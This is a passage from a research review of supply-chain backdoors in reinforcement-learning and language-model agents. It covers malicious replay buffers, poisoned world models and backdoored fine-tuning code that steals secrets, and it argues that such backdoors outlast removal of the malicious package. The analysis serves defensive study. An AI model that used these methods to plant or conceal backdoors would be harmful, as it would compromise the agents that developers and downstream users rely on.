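Vyas and colleagues had to add a term for components to their notation before they could describe TrojanentRL. The standard notation plausibly made this kind of attack easier to overlook, but it did not prevent such work. Rathbun and colleagues analysed Daze as a modified decision problem, and Boisvert and colleagues organised their study of language-model agents by entry point, separating poisoned data, a backdoored base model and a compromised environment.

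Researchers may also have had little incentive to make the attacker's access realistic. The usual measures of an attack don't reflect how hard it would be to get into the victim's system, so an attack that needs complete control can look better than one that needs only a published package. The measures are well documented, but their influence on what researchers study is an inference. It has some support from Vyas, who remarked that he reported the success rate because a reviewer asked for it.

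Liu, Vyas, Rathbun and their colleagues all criticise earlier attacks for assuming too much access. Each group had an interest in making this criticism, because it was presenting an attack that it said needed less. Still, their papers suggest that realistic access has become a selling point, which may be why three such attacks appeared in nine months.

A third explanation is that an attacker who can run code has simpler aims. Liu and colleagues argue this, and credential thefts in recorded incidents also suggest it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* studies a more direct attack of this kind, in which malicious code searches the user's training data for secrets. The attack does not require altered weights or advance knowledge of what to steal.

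This probably explains criminals' behaviour better than researchers', because researchers can study attacks that nobody has yet found profitable. Most published attacks on agents offer no obvious way to make money.

The variety of training code is a further obstacle, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Someone who writes a malicious buffer can't know what form each user's observations and actions will take. Riaño and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. They needed separate attacks for agents that train a policy inside the world model and agents that use the model to plan, and they do not claim that either attack would work on both. Variety matters less for attacks that work through the agent's ordinary experience, such as Daze and SCAB, which both worked on agents trained with PPO and with DQN.

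Vyas and colleagues say that users leave buffers alone because training code is fragile. That fragility could equally discourage attackers, because their changes might make the agent perform badly and prompt the user to investigate. There is little direct evidence for either effect.

The main supply-chain incidents apparently did not involve model training, which may have made component-specific backdoors seem less urgent to study. But this can't explain why they have been studied less in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where researchers put backdoors into loss code, network definitions and compilers between 2020 and 2022 without waiting for real attacks of this kind.

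Finally, machine learning and software security are partly separate fields with different standards. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) gives the example of random numbers. Cryptographers need numbers that an attacker can't predict, while machine learning often needs numbers that follow a particular distribution. The paper concludes that machine learning needs its own threat models and standards for randomness.

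The author lists of the supervised studies suggest that a few people who work across the fields can make a large difference. Ilia Shumailov co-wrote the study of data ordering, both of the main studies of backdoored architectures, and the study of malicious compilers. Ross Anderson, a prominent computer security researcher, also co-wrote the data-ordering study. If one small network of researchers produced much of the supervised literature on components, reinforcement learning may have fewer such studies because no similar group took up the subject. This explanation is an inference, but it requires fewer assumptions than the idea that a whole field had a blind spot.

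### Whether a malicious buffer is just malware

A sceptic could argue that the gap hardly matters because a malicious buffer is ordinary malware. Developers already guard against bad packages with controls such as pinned versions and code review, and if they find malware they can remove it and replace any stolen passwords. These steps are the same whether the package steals files or changes rewards, so on this view, showing that a package can also backdoor an agent gives defenders nothing new to do.

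The objection is right about prevention, because any measure that stops people from installing malicious packages will also stop a malicious buffer. Vyas and colleagues do not propose a delivery method that ordinary software security has overlooked.

The objection is weaker once the package has put the backdoor in the agent's weights. Uninstalling the package does not remove the backdoor, and a malware scanner would not find it there. The backdoor also remains in every copy of the agent and may persist in agents that other people fine-tune from it.

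Suppose a company trained 40 agents with a malicious buffer over three months. It could replace its passwords in an afternoon, but to deal with the backdoors it would have to identify the agents trained with that version of the library, withdraw them and retrain them. Retraining would take 400 hours of computing at ten hours per agent, and the company could not recall agents that other people had already downloaded.

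Conventional software has the same problem. A company that discovers its compiler was malicious must replace the compiler and rebuild the programs compiled with it. The equivalent remedy for an agent is to retrain it from scratch with a clean buffer, which should remove the backdoor. But retraining an agent usually costs more than rebuilding a program, and many developers keep poorer records of how they trained an agent than of how they built their software. Recovery is therefore harder than the objection assumes, although a malicious buffer is not a wholly new kind of threat.

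The objection also applies less well to other components. Isolation would not stop SCAB's opponent, for example, and a poisoned world model need not contain malicious code. A user could load it from a file format that can't run programs and still train a backdoored agent with it.
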